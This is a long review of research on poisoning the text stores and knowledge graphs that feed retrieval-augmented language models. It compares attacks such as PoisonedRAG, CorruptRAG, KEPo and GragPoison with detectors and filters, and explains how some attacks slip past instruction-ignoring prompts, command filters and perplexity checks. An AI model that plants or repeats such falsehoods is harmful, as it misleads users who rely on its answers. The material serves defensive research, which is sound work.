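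Planting only one passage lowers the success rate from 96% to 60% on HotpotQA and from 92% to 64% on Natural Questions. But passages designed to work alone do better. Zhang, Chen and colleagues planted one passage per question on Natural Questions, with GPT-4o-mini answering. PoisonedRAG's passages succeeded on 69% of questions, while those from their own attack, CorruptRAG, succeeded on 95% to 97%.

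A filter that looks for duplicates or clusters has nothing to detect when only one passage is planted. *TrustRAG* avoids deleting a group that contains one planted passage alongside clean ones, to protect the clean passages, so its first stage lets a single planted passage through by design.

Detectors that look for an outlier have the opposite weakness. Dahal and Xiong tested two that use the similarity scores from the search. One measures the gap between the retrieved passages' scores, and the other measures their spread. A planted passage stands out if it matches the question unusually well. The thresholds allowed 1% false alarms on clean questions, and the system declined to answer whenever either detector raised an alarm.

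| Attacker's answers that the score-gap detector stopped | One planted passage | Five planted passages |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 59 of 60 | 0 of 96 |
| Natural Questions | 32 of 64 | 1 of 92 |

The five planted passages often filled all five places in the retrieval results, leaving no clean passages to compare them with. All the scores were then high, so none stood out. The spread detector gave nearly the same results, and the pattern was similar when a different model, Mistral-7B, answered the questions.

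Clustering and score gaps might complement each other, because clustering needs several planted passages and score gaps work best with one. Running both would also produce the false alarms of both. The score-gap detector was much weaker on Natural Questions even with one planted passage, and an attacker could presumably make detection harder by writing a passage that matched the question less closely. Dahal and Xiong report results only for one and five planted passages, so it's unclear how either type of detector would do against two or three.

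Adding true passages to the store can weaken an attack without detecting it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that this cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 69% to 14%, but CorruptRAG's only from 97% to 80%. Zhang, Xin and colleagues added 30 correct passages for each question in Natural Questions, and put the question at the start of each passage. PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 62% to 3%, and that of a CorruptRAG variant from 88% to 20%. Ordinary true text would probably help less, because it doesn't start with the question. Few owners could write 30 passages for every question someone might ask, and the false passages would still be in the store.

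### Disagreement between passages

If most of the retrieved passages are genuine, a planted one should contradict them. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) applies this idea in a system called RobustRAG, which splits the retrieved passages into groups, has the model answer from each group separately, and then combines the answers. If each of five passages forms its own group and one is planted, only one of the five answers can be affected.

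RobustRAG tries to resist poisoning without labeling any passage as false. In the benchmark by Zhang, Xin and colleagues, it halved PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions, from 62% to 31%. It also raised accuracy under attack from 27% to 43%, still well below the 82% that the undefended system reached when it wasn't attacked. Planted passages filled nearly all of the five retrieved places, and RobustRAG should do worst in that situation because it relies on most retrieved passages being genuine.

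A system could also treat disagreement between the separate answers as a warning. This would be the closest equivalent in text to finding two values for one relation in a graph, and like that conflict, it wouldn't show which answer is wrong. It would also depend on the model recognising that two answers conflict.

Kumar and Sahaym tried to detect contradictions directly (last row of the first table). Their filter uses a model trained to judge whether one text contradicts another, and keeps the largest set of passages that don't conflict. It caught 6.5% of the planted passages and wrongly flagged 46% of the clean ones, probably because the five planted passages agreed with each other and so formed the largest consistent set. The filter might do better against one planted passage among nine clean ones. The comparisons took about seven seconds per question on an ordinary processor, around 14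 times as long as the perplexity filter.

### The model's internal activations

The detectors described so far need only the passages or the answers. An owner who runs the language model can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes internally while producing an answer. *RevPRAG* (2024) collects activations from normal answers and from answers caused by planted passages, then trains a second model to tell them apart. The second model can run alongside the system and flag an answer as it appears.

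RevPRAG's method doesn't depend on whether a passage looks odd, which is an advantage against fluent lies. However, it flags an answer rather than a passage, so somebody still has to find the planted text. It also needs training examples, which come from attacking a system and recording the results. A detector trained on one attack may learn traces that another attack doesn't leave.

*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) presents a related method, TRACE, which estimates how strongly individual tokens (the pieces of words that a model processes) influence the answer, and uses this to identify the answer that the attacker wanted. With settings chosen for detection, TRACE detected more than 90% of attacks on nearly all the models tested. With different settings, chosen to limit false alarms, it kept the false alarm rate below 10%. A compromise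 setting kept detection above 80% overall. With this setting, the best result was on Phi-4-mini, a small model, with over 90% detection and just over 10% false alarms.

If attacks are rare, a detector with a 10% false-alarm rate would mostly flag ordinary questions, but it could still help decide which answers get a second check that takes more work.

### Conflict with what the model or a reference already knows

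None of these signals directly measures whether a claim is true. *Trustworthy RAG* (2026) tested a detector that combines several surface signals and found that it caught at most 40% of a mixed set of planted claims. Changing the thresholds, the weights or the number of retrieved passages didn't help, and the paper concluded that finding the rest requires outside knowledge, for example from a structured knowledge base. The evidence for a fixed ceiling is thin, because each run had only 15 planted samples, of which the detector caught at most six. But a ceiling fits the result for fluent text above, where the wording of a good false passage was much like that of a true one.

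The easiest source of outside knowledge to use is the language model itself. In TrustRAG's second stage, the model answers from its own knowledge and the passages left after filtering. Dahal and Xiong tested an adapted version on HotpotQA with one planted passage per question. The defence removed the attacker's target from 20 of 100 answers but introduced it into 20 others, so 60 answers contained the target both with and without the defence.

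They then read those 40 pairs of answers. In 14 of the 20 apparent new failures, the model had mentioned the false claim to question or reject it. The model had detected the falsehood in these cases, but a simple search for the target had counted them as successful attacks. A language model used as a judge found that 35 answers endorsed the target without the defence and 11 with it. It was uncertain about roughly ten answers in each condition. On 95 other outputs, the judge agreed with human labels in 64 cases, and most of the differences were cases where it had given no clear verdict.

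The filter in TrustRAG's first stage normally doesn't remove a lone planted passage, so most of this improvement probably came from the model's own knowledge. However, Natural Questions and HotpotQA draw on Wikipedia, which language models have learned well. The model's own knowledge would help less with questions about small suppliers or a company's internal policies, where retrieval is most useful.

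A knowledge graph can supply the missing reference for checking text. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues studied falsehoods planted in training data rather than in a retrieval store. They replaced 0.001% of the training text with medical misinformation, and the resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors. Standard medical tests did not reveal the problem, because the corrupted models scored as well as clean ones.

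Their defence picks out the medical claims in a model's answer, looks for matching relationships in a biomedical knowledge graph, and flags any claim without a match as suspect. It detected 91.9% of the harmful content, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 85.7%. These figures imply a precision of about 80%, so roughly one flag in five was wrong.

That is a much better result than the style detectors achieved on fluent text, although the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. The method makes the closed-world assumption, treating a missing triple as a sign of falsehood. This suits a field where most established relationships are already on record, but even there a new and true finding would look like misinformation. The method also depends on the graph containing no planted triples. If an attacker added a triple for a false drug interaction, any answer that repeated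 it would pass the check.

*KGV* (2024) describes a similar check for the cyberattack reports that security teams share, which may be unreliable. A language model extracts a report's main claims, and the system compares them with a graph whose nodes are paragraphs of text and whose edges connect paragraphs with similar meanings. This graph has no typed relations between named entities, so it isn't a knowledge graph in the sense used here, and a language model still has to interpret prose to make the comparison. KGV improved the models' assessments of threat reports, which is evidence for checking claims against organised reference text, but not for checking them against triples.

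## Experiments on detecting false triples in knowledge graphs

A triple has almost no wording to examine, so a detector for graphs mostly has to judge how well a triple fits the others. Testing such a detector requires triples known to be false, but reliable labels for real errors are scarce or absent, according to *A Survey of Task-Oriented Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (2025). Researchers therefore usually create false triples themselves, and a detector's score depends heavily on how they do it.

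### Early tests with manufactured errors

*Triple Trustworthiness Measurement for Knowledge Graph* (Jia, Xiang and Chen, 2019) presents KGTtm, a neural network that gives each triple a confidence between 0 and 1. It combines three estimates, one of which is how likely the two entities are to be related at all. To calculate this, an algorithm places one unit of "resource" on the subject, lets it flow along the graph's links and measures how much reaches the object.

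Another estimate uses an embedding, which represents every entity and relation as a list of numbers. A program adjusts the numbers until subject plus relation comes out close to the object for the triples in the graph. The misfit of a triple is then the distance

E(s, r, o) = ‖s + r − o‖,

and a smaller distance gives more confidence. The remaining estimate looks for indirect routes between the two entities. For example, if the graph records that Osama bin Laden was born in Riyadh and that Riyadh is in Saudi Arabia, this supports a triple that gives his nationality as Saudi.

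Jia and colleagues used FB15K, an extract from Freebase with 14,951 entities and 592,213 triples. For each true triple they made a false one by replacing its subject, relation or object. A replacement entity had to appear in the same position in some other triple, so Newton's nationality could become American but not Google. The best version of KGTtm classified 98.1% of the test triples correctly. TransE, a standard embedding method, reached 86.8%.

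Two features of the test probably made it easier. First, Jia and colleagues built the network of links and routes from all 592,213 triples, which included the true test triples but not the false ones. A planted triple would be in the graph too. Second, as TahmasebiMoradi and colleagues point out, FB15K records many facts in both directions, with one relation for a film's director and another for a director's films. The reversed copy of a true triple almost confirms it, and a manufactured falsehood has no such copy. Researchers later removed these pairs to make a harder test set, FB15k-237.

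In *Biomedical Knowledge Graph Refinement with Embedding and Logic Rules*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2020) tested how well "poisoning" triples could be detected in part of a COVID-19 graph, with 3,000 entities and 376,505 links. They generated 10,000 random triples that the full graph didn't contain. To check that these were false, they looked up 100 of them in PubMed, a database of medical papers, and on Google, and found no support for 97.

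The BioGRER detector combines an embedding with rules found in the graph, including rules that count against a triple. In one example, the gene MKRN3 produces a protein that interacts with the protein NPTX1. A gene doesn't normally produce the proteins that its own protein interacts with, so one rule counts against a triple in which MKRN3 produces NPTX1. All the embedding methods in the comparison accepted this false triple, but BioGRER rejected it.

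On a test set with 5,000 false and 5,000 true triples, the best version of BioGRER found 29% of the false ones, and 75% of the triples it flagged were false, so it wrongly flagged about 10% of the true triples. Nearly all of its success came from the rules that count against a triple. Without them, the F1 score fell from 42% to 9%.

CHEEP, an older method that checks triples against patterns derived from the schema, had a precision of 99.7% but a recall of only 2.7%, even though the false triples were random. CHEEP isn't a plain type check, so we can't tell from its recall how many of the random triples broke a type rule.

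BioGRER's lead over the embedding methods is less certain, because some of the published scores don't fit the test set. TransE's published recall of 8.14% means it detected 407 of the 5,000 false triples. At its published precision of 6.79%, it must have flagged nearly 6,000 triples, about 5,590 of them true, but the set has only 5,000 true triples.

BioGRER also assumes that a set of triples is true and judges the doubtful ones against it. This suits an owner who checks new submissions against a trusted graph, but somebody who suspects that a graph already contains planted triples has no trusted set to start from.

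### Finding a few errors among many true triples

Half the triples in the test sets for KGTtm and BioGRER were false. *Enhancing Large Language Models with Reliable Knowledge Graphs* (2025) reports a more realistic test of CAGED, a detector that combines an embedding with a second training method. The researchers made 5% of the triples in NELL-995 false, and each detector ranked all the triples by how suspicious they were.

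Among the 5% of triples that CAGED ranked as most suspicious, 51.6% were false, compared with 38.3% for TransE and an expected 5% for random flagging. Since 5% of all triples were false, CAGED also found 51.6% of the errors. When it flagged 15% of the triples, it found about 75% of the errors, but only a quarter of its flags were correct.

Some of the apparent false alarms may have been correct. The 2025 survey cites an estimate that about 26% of the triples in NELL, the source of the NELL-995 test set, are wrong. If some of those errors are also in the test set, a detector that flagged them would lose points.

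However, planted triples may make up much less than 5% of a graph. If only 0.5% of the triples were false and CAGED kept the same recall and false-alarm rate, its precision would be about 9%.

*Investigating Robustness and Interpretability of Link Prediction via Adversarial Modifications* (2019) searched for false triples only among the neighbours of chosen facts. The researchers added one random false triple next to each of 100 facts and retrained an embedding. They then looked for the neighbouring triple whose removal would least change the embedding's confidence in the fact, reasoning that an error fits badly with its surroundings. This identified the false triple in 42% of cases in one version of the test and 55% in another. The method would probably do worse against a triple planted to change an answer, because such a triple should have a large influence on the prediction.

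### Language models as judges

A language model can check a triple against what it learned in training or against evidence from a search. *ThinkEval* (2025) used GPT-4o to filter triples before adding them to a graph. GPT-4o accepted 81 triples, of which 71 were valid, and rejected 12 valid ones, giving a precision of 88% and a recall of 86% for valid triples. These figures don't include how many invalid triples it rejected, so they can't be used to calculate the share of false triples it detected.

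Such judges struggle with obscure entities. *CREATE* (2026) compared researchers' labels for 346 triples with the verdicts of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, whose most common errors involved little-known entities. For example, the model found "no verifiable record" of a musician called Rick McPhail and wrongly rejected a triple linking him to the German musician Thees Uhlmann. A judge that treats unfamiliar names as invented will produce many false alarms about obscure entities.

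Searching the web helps, but the quality of the search matters. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026) compared three judges on triples that language models had generated:

| Judge | True | Plausible | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, fixed search queries | 79.9% | 0% | 19.9% |
| Opus 4.7, writes its own queries | 76.2% | 19.2% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, writes its own queries | 83.9% | 11.7% | 1.4% |

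Two human annotators found 2% and 1% of the triples false. If 2% is right, at most about one in ten of Llama-4-Scout's "false" verdicts was correct. The other two judges' rates were much closer to the human ones, though they may have flagged different triples. The judges also used different models, so the search queries may not explain the whole gap.

*BLADE* (2026) describes a stricter procedure in which three language models judge each triple. A judge may call a triple false only when the supplied evidence clearly contradicts it, and must answer "uncertain" when evidence is missing or ambiguous. Under the main rule, a label counts only if all three judges agree, cite evidence and have a confidence of at least 0.80. This should prevent mistakes like the one about McPhail. The procedure would also probably mark a false headquarters planted for a small supplier as uncertain, because no source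 would contradict it.

### Random and plausible falsehoods

Random errors are a poor model of a planted claim. *Knowledge Graph Error Detection with Contrastive Confidence Adaption* (2023) adds three kinds of error to two standard graphs, at a total rate of 5%. Random errors replace any part of a triple with a random entity or relation. Semantically similar errors use a replacement that resembles the original. Adversarial errors use a replacement from the ten most likely answers given by a TransE model trained on the graph.

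The adversarial errors should be especially hard for an embedding-based detector to catch, because an embedding has already scored them as likely. They may also include a few true statements that are missing from the graph.

Comparing scores across studies doesn't show how much plausibility matters. KGTtm did far better on errors that usually had the right type than BioGRER did on random ones. One would expect the opposite, and the difference probably comes from the test designs. A fair comparison has to test the same system on both kinds of falsehood. *RAG Safety* did this with systems that answer questions from a graph, so the gap it found is in how well they resist falsehoods, not how well they detect them.

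### The *RAG Safety* experiments

Zhao, Chen and colleagues attacked four systems that retrieve triples from a knowledge graph for a language model. They used two sets of test questions based on Freebase, WebQSP (1,628 questions) and the harder CWQ (3,531 questions). Each question came with its own part of Freebase, about 4,200 triples on average.

For each question, GPT-4 proposed five wrong answers that might sound plausible, and the researchers matched them to entities already in the graph. They then inserted up to four triples per wrong answer to complete a chain from the question's subject to that answer. This added at most 20 triples per question, about 0.5% of the triples in an average subgraph. For comparison, they also inserted 20 triples per question made by taking true triples about the question's subject and replacing the other entity at random.

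The table gives the F1 score on WebQSP, which compares a system's list of answers with the correct list.

| System | No attack | Random triples | Targeted triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoG | 70.3 | 67.4 | 38.1 |
| GCR | 71.1 | 70.1 | 63.9 |
| SubgraphRAG | 66.9 | 66.1 | 50.2 |
| G-retriever | 52.4 | 52.2 | 46.3 |

RoG lost 32 points to the targeted triples and 3 to the random ones. Across the four systems, the targeted triples did 7 to 32 times as much damage as the random ones. For the three systems tested on CWQ, the ratio was only 2 to 4, partly because random triples did more harm there.

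Plausibility is only part of the explanation. The targeted triples also formed chains that led from the question to a wrong answer, while the random ones were only near the question's subject. To separate the two effects, a researcher would have to compare plausible and implausible triples in the same positions.

One question asked which language is spoken in the place that appointed Michelle Bachelet, a former president of Chile, to a government position. Before the attack, RoG went from Bachelet to her nationality, Chile, and from Chile to Spanish. Afterwards it also retrieved triples listing Portuguese, French, German and Dutch among Chile's official languages, and one giving Bachelet's nationality as German. It answered Italian, German, French and Spanish.

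A type check wouldn't catch these planted triples, because they use languages and countries where those are expected. A rule allowing only one value per relation wouldn't work either, because the correct answer for Chile lists five languages, including Aymara and Rapa Nui. But the triples are easier to notice as a group than individually. Anyone who looked at the entry for Chile would see several new European languages, and a program could flag a sudden increase in the number of values.

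RoG often kept the right answer but added wrong ones. At least one correct answer still appeared for 76% of the WebQSP questions, down from 86%, but the share of questions with exactly the right list fell from 46% to 9%. A planted answer came first in RoG's list for 43% of the questions, compared with 14% for GCR. This may be because RoG uses a model trained on the graph to write the answer, while GCR uses such a model to propose candidates and a general model to choose among them.

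Zhao, Chen and colleagues examined retrieval and answering separately for RoG and SubgraphRAG. Both retrieved at least one planted triple for over 90% of the questions, but the language model ignored many of these triples. On CWQ, SubgraphRAG repeated a planted answer for only about half of the questions where it had retrieved one. When a response included a planted answer, that answer usually made up a large part of it.

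According to the paper, planting more than four triples per wrong answer did little extra damage and would raise the risk of detection.

### Are models that reason better over graphs easier to mislead?

Zhao, Chen and colleagues conclude that language models with stronger graph reasoning are more sensitive to poisoning. They tested this by giving six models the same triples that RoG had retrieved and comparing their F1 scores on WebQSP.

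| Model | No attack | Attack | Points lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0 | 22.8 | 18.2 | 44% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.2 | 32.0 | 22.2 | 41% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 56.5 | 36.2 | 20.3 | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 57.7 | 33.0 | 24.7 | 43% |
| GPT-4 | 61.3 | 37.3 | 24.0 | 39% |
| RoG's own model | 70.3 | 38.1 | 32.3 | 46% |

The better models mostly lost more points, but they also started with higher scores. The proportion of points lost shows no clear trend, and the weakest model lost almost as large a proportion as the strongest. Zhao, Chen and colleagues call the differences in robustness marginal.

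The most useful comparison is between the first and last rows, because RoG's own model is a version of Llama-2-7B trained to reason over the graph. Training raised the score from 41 to 70 without an attack and from 23 to 38 under attack, but the share of the score lost to the attack barely changed. This suggests that training on a graph improves a model's use of triples without teaching it to distrust false ones. The newest model in the test dates from early 2025, so current models may behave differently.

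### What *RAG Safety* leaves untested

Zhao, Chen and colleagues describe their attack as stealthy because it plants few triples and uses only existing names, but they didn't run a detector or a schema check on the planted triples. These restrictions prevent alarms about unknown names but don't ensure that the triples fit the schema.

Some of the planted triples probably contain entities of the wrong type. When the researchers couldn't complete a chain from existing triples, or got fewer than four triples for a wrong answer, they linked the question to the answer through an entity chosen at random. Suppose the chain goes from Bachelet to her nationality to a language, and the random entity is a film. The attack would plant one triple that names the film as Bachelet's nationality and another that gives the film a spoken language, as if it were a country. A type check could reject both.

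Few entities in a general graph are countries, so most random links in a chain like this would fail a type check. The paper doesn't report how often the researchers used random links, so it's unclear how much of the damage a type check would have prevented. The wrong answers had no strict type check either. GPT-4 chose them to sound plausible, and a program matched each one to a similar name in the graph, which could sometimes pick the wrong entity.

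A direct test would be to delete the planted triples that break Freebase's type rules and measure the F1 scores again. If RoG's score stayed near 38, that would be good evidence that structure offers little protection against this attack. If it rose to near 67, the level under random changes, most of the effect would have depended on triples that a simple check can remove.

### Filtering the graph

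Xi, Du and colleagues (2023), in *On the Security Risks of Knowledge Graph Reasoning*, tested a filter on planted facts that were plausible by design. They planted a fact only if the graph already contained its relation between the categories of its two entities. For example, they could link a type of cyberattack to a piece of malware with "launched by" because the graph contained other facts of that form. This restriction works much like a type rule, so a type check alone would be unlikely to find these facts.

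The filter scored every fact in the graph by how well it fitted an embedding and removed the worst-fitting 10% or 30%. The planted facts were likely to fit well, because the attack had chosen them partly by the same kind of score, computed on a partial copy of the graph.

Removing more facts weakened the attack. When the filter removed 30% of facts instead of 10%, the share of software vulnerability questions with the attacker's answer among the top five fell by 0.23. But the filter also made answers to unattacked questions worse. The table shows how often a correct answer to those questions was among the top five.

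| Questions about | Nothing removed | 10% removed | 30% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software vulnerabilities | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| Medical diagnosis | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| General facts (Freebase) | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.48 |

The cybersecurity graph had about 996,000 facts, so even the milder filter deleted nearly 100,000. Xi and colleagues treated 200 planted facts as a large number for an attack. If the filter had caught all 200, only 0.2% of the deleted facts would have been planted. Such a filter could still help choose which facts a person should check first, but the results are a strong argument against letting it delete facts automatically.

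### Training the model to resist a corrupted graph

Fei, Fei and colleagues, in the conference poster *DMI-RAG* (2026), trained the language model instead of cleaning the graph. The model learns to prefer answers based on the clean graph over answers based on a corrupted one, and to recognise how a corrupted set of connections differs from a sound one. Another model makes the training harder over time by producing corruptions that are increasingly confusing but still plausible.

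They tested this on a graph from Wikidata after corrupting up to 30% of its triples, with equal numbers of insertions, deletions and changed relations. At 30%, the trained model's share of exactly correct answers on HotpotQA fell from 46.2% to 39.8%, a relative drop of 13.9%. The best competing method's share fell from 43.1% to 30.2%, a relative drop of 29.9%. At 10% corruption, the relative drops were 4.2% and 12.3%.

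These figures measure resistance, and the attack is very different from the one in *RAG Safety*, where the attacker added about 0.5% more triples and aimed each one at a particular question. A model that copes with widespread damage may still follow a few well-placed false triples.

The poster reports a detection rate of 100% against an attacker who knows the defence and targets one part of it. Against an attacker who targets both parts, it reports detection at least as good as for random corruption. This would mean that carefully designed falsehoods are no harder to find than random ones, contrary to what most of the field expects. However, Fei and colleagues don't define the detector, give a false-alarm rate or include a table of detection results, so the claim is weakly supported. The poster also cites PoisonedRAG as showing that 5 to 10 planted triples can change an answer, although that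 attack plants text passages.

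## Experiments that put the same poisoned text into both kinds of store

The experiments on text and the experiments on graphs used different falsehoods, so their scores don't show which kind of store makes falsehoods easier to detect. A more direct test is to plant the same passages in one collection of documents and give the collection to two systems, one that searches the text itself and one that first builds a graph from it. At least two studies have done this. Both measured how often each system went wrong after the planting, which is a measure of resistance, but not how easily somebody could find the planted claim in each store.

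### PoisonedRAG against text and against a graph

Liang and colleagues tried the PoisonedRAG attack on conventional text retrieval and on GraphRAG. The table shows the attack's success rate on MuSiQue, a set of questions that need facts from several passages, and on a set of cyber-security questions.

| Questions | Text retrieval | GraphRAG |
|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 88.4% | 57.6% |
| Cyber-security | 97.4% | 68.4% |

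The attack's success rate was about 30 points lower on GraphRAG than on text retrieval for both question sets. On MuSiQue, the attack failed on 42% of the questions with GraphRAG, compared with 12% with text retrieval. It still succeeded against GraphRAG on more than half of the questions.

It isn't entirely clear whether these success rates are untargeted or targeted. Liang and colleagues give the untargeted formula, but the same two GraphRAG figures also appear in their results for attacks that aim at a particular answer, so the comparison probably counts only the attacker's answers. If it counted every wrong answer, part of the gap could come from one system being better at MuSiQue.

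A second comparison avoids this problem. In *KEPo*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) counted an attack as successful only if GPT-4o judged that the response supported the attacker's answer and contained nothing that conflicted with it. They used MuSiQue and two question sets from a benchmark made for graph systems, one about little-known fiction from before the 20th century and the other about cancer treatment guidelines.

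Across the three sets, PoisonedRAG succeeded on 79.8% of questions with text retrieval. It succeeded on 40.1% with GraphRAG's local search, which starts from the entities that best match the question and follows their links. With global search, which ranks the summaries of whole communities of entities, the rate fell to 10.7%. Chen and colleagues explain that the rates differ because a few planted passages have little effect on the summary of a large community.

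The two studies found nearly the same gap on MuSiQue, where they overlap. Chen and colleagues measured 84.2% for text retrieval and 53.6% for GraphRAG's local search, a gap of 30.6 points, and Liang and colleagues found a gap of 30.8 points. The gap remains among questions answered correctly before the attack, with average rates of 78.3% for text and 31.5% for local search.

Chen and colleagues used a simplified open-source version of GraphRAG because the full system is expensive to run. The simplified version's global search also works differently from the original's, so the 10.7% is less certain than the figure for local search.

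### Why GraphRAG resisted

Liang and colleagues give two reasons, which concern different stages of the process. When GraphRAG builds its graph, a language model reads each passage and may omit or correct a false claim. For example, a model that has learned that Aeroflot is based in Moscow might read a planted passage placing its headquarters in Stockholm and record Moscow, or record no headquarters.

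Even if the false claim enters the graph, it may rank low in searches. GraphRAG ranks well-connected entities higher, and a short planted passage usually adds few links. According to Chen and colleagues, PoisonedRAG's passages tend to form small communities with few or no links to the rest of the graph, so the search rarely retrieves them.

If the extraction model corrects falsehoods using its own knowledge, the graph should help more with well-known facts than with obscure ones. The results only partly fit this. The drop from text retrieval to local search was 57 points for the cancer guidelines, which a language model probably knows fairly well, and 31 points for the obscure fiction. But it was also 31 points for MuSiQue, whose questions draw on Wikipedia. Neither study reports how many false claims the extraction step removed and how many entered the graph but ranked low, so it is unknown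 how much each of the two reasons contributes.

When the model corrects a planted claim during extraction, no false triple enters the graph, but nobody detects the attempt, and the poisoned passage stays in the document collection. A claim that ranks low in retrieval is still in the graph and may come up for a differently worded question.

A system could turn silent corrections into warnings by comparing each triple with the passage it came from. If the passage places Aeroflot in Stockholm and the triple places it in Moscow, a support check like the one in *GraphMERT* would flag the triple as unsupported. The triple is true, but a person who investigated the flag would find the poisoned passage.

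### Text written for the graph

PoisonedRAG uses passages designed to do well in a text search. Liang and colleagues tested GragPoison, an attack whose text is written to poison a graph. It targets relations that several questions depend on, so one false relation can cause wrong answers to all of them. Its success rate on graph systems reached 98%, about the same as PoisonedRAG's best result against text.

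Chen and colleagues also tested GragPoison, which they rebuilt from its published description. They tested it along with CorruptRAG, the single-passage attack on text retrieval, and their own attack, KEPo. A KEPo passage presents the true claim as an older view that newer evidence has replaced, which links the falsehood to entities already in the graph. PoisonedRAG used five passages per question and the others used one. The table shows the average success rates over the three sets of questions.

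| System | PoisonedRAG | CorruptRAG | GragPoison | KEPo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text retrieval | 79.8% | 79.9% | 79.5% | 79.8% |
| GraphRAG, local search | 40.1% | 54.1% | 53.8% | 72.2% |
| GraphRAG, global search | 10.7% | 18.7% | 10.7% | 31.7% |
| LightRAG, local search | 33.1% | 57.8% | 49.1% | 65.3% |
| LightRAG, global search | 27.2% | 42.3% | 36.9% | 50.3% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 45.6% | 52.4% | 46.9% | 61.7% |

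Like GraphRAG, LightRAG and HippoRAG 2 build a graph from documents. All four attacks did about equally well against text, but their success against the graphs varied widely. GraphRAG's local search outperformed text retrieval by 40 points with PoisonedRAG and by 8 points with KEPo. On MuSiQue alone, the difference with KEPo was only 2 points.

So the first comparison, with PoisonedRAG, overstates how much a graph protects against an attacker who knows the store is a graph. PoisonedRAG's text was written for a different kind of search, so it was likely to work less well on a graph. A fairer comparison uses the strongest attack on each kind of store, and in that comparison the graph's advantage in local search is small.

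The graph still has some advantage. Chen and colleagues also tested a version of KEPo that links the planted passages for several questions, for a total of five attacks on five graph configurations with three sets of questions. In all 75 combinations, the attack succeeded less often on the graph than on text. This is stronger evidence that structure helps than either paper's headline suggests, since both emphasise how vulnerable the graph systems are.

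GragPoison did far worse in this table than in Liang and colleagues' own tests. Their "up to 98%" is a best case, while the attack's average success rate here against GraphRAG's local search was 54%, although it reached 80% on MuSiQue. The rebuilt attack may also be weaker than the original, and the stricter judge probably lowered the success rates of every attack.

KEPo's success rate changed little with the language model that wrote the answers. Chen and colleagues ran LightRAG with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3-14B and Llama 3.1 8B, and on each set of questions the four success rates were within 5 points of each other. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, so stronger models might resist more.

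### Attempts to detect the planted text

Liang and colleagues tested whether perplexity could separate GragPoison's passages from clean text. The ROC AUC was 0.53, close to chance, when GPT-4o had written the passages and 0.68 when a Llama model had. Even an AUC of 0.68 would be of little use in practice. If the scores of clean and planted text both followed a normal distribution with the same spread, a filter that wrongly flagged 1% of clean passages would find about 5% of the planted ones.

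They also paraphrased the users' questions, in case the attack depended on exact wording. This lowered the attack's success rate by 0 to 3 points. Chen and colleagues tried the same defence on KEPo, where it lowered the success rate by at most 0.3 points.

Chen and colleagues tried two more defences. One told the answering model to ignore any instructions in the retrieved material, and the other filtered out text with suspicious patterns, such as commands. None of the three defences lowered KEPo's success rate by more than 0.6 points, and at least 98.6% of the planted text remained in place.

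These results show only that defences against other attacks don't stop KEPo. Its passages contain no commands, so filtering out commands or telling the model to ignore them doesn't help. Paraphrasing helps against passages that match the wording of a question, but KEPo doesn't rely on such a match. Chen and colleagues didn't test a check for false claims in either the text or the graph.

One of their examples shows what such a check might look for. The genuine guidelines list MRI, CT scans, colonoscopy and other methods for diagnosing rectal cancer. The planted passage says studies have found limits to MRI and colonoscopy, and that a "2024 International Oncology Report" prefers PET scans and genetic profiling. That report appears to be invented, which a person could find out by searching for it. But a rule limiting how many values a relation can have wouldn't flag anything, since a disease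 can have many diagnostic methods.

A falsehood presented as an update can also be hard to detect in a relation that normally has one value. Suppose a planted passage says that Aeroflot has moved its head office from Moscow to Stockholm. The graph may then hold two headquarters with different dates, as it would if the company had really moved. The dates that help a graph accept true changes would also make this false one look valid.

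Chen and colleagues explain KEPo's success with a version of perplexity that measures how surprising a new text Y is to a model that has already read an existing text X:

C-PPL(Y | X) = p(Y | X)^(−1/|Y|),

where |Y| is the number of tokens in Y. Suppose a false claim has 20 tokens and a probability of 2^−100 given the stored facts. Its conditional perplexity is 2^5, or 32. Now suppose that the attacker first adds a story of 20 tokens that leads up to the claim. If the story has a probability of 2^−60 and makes the claim almost certain, the whole text has 40 tokens and a probability of about 2^−60, so its conditional perplexity is 2^1.5, or about 2.8.

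Part of this drop comes from averaging over a longer text. Chen and colleagues also assume that the claim becomes almost certain after the story, and they report no measured values. Still, their argument suggests that an owner could try to detect poisoned text by scoring each new passage on how surprising it is given what the store already contains about the same subject. This would catch blunt contradictions like PoisonedRAG's, but a passage that explains the contradiction away would be much harder to catch.

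### Changing a few words in a trusted document

An attacker may also be able to alter documents that are already in the collection. Wen, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this in *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs*, using *The Little Prince* and three Wikipedia articles, on the financial crisis of 2007–2008, the Japanese asset price bubble and the Russo-Ukrainian war. GPT-4o wrote 20 to 30 questions about each document, and people checked them.

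One attack rewrites a few passages about a well-connected entity so that GraphRAG gives a chosen wrong answer. It succeeded on 91% of the targeted questions on average. PoisonedRAG's added passages succeeded on 70% with the same system, much higher than the 40% or less that Chen and colleagues measured. This may be partly because the collection was a single document, so a few planted passages made up a larger share of it.

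The other attack makes small changes to pronouns and names, without introducing any particular false claim, so that the extraction model no longer links mentions of the same thing. One person or place then becomes several unconnected nodes.

Changing 60 words in the article on the Russo-Ukrainian war left only 28% of the original links in GraphRAG's graph. Accuracy fell from 95% to 50% with GraphRAG and from 90% to 45% with LightRAG. For comparison, replacing words with synonyms lowered accuracy only to 85% in both systems.

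Wen and colleagues emphasise that the changes affected less than 0.05% of the text, but the true share is probably higher. They give the length of *The Little Prince* as 94,496 words, while the English translation has roughly 17,000, so their figure looks like a count of characters. If the same is true of the war article, its reported 134,072 words are actually about 22,000, and the 60 changes are about 0.27% of the text. This is still a very small change for such a large effect.

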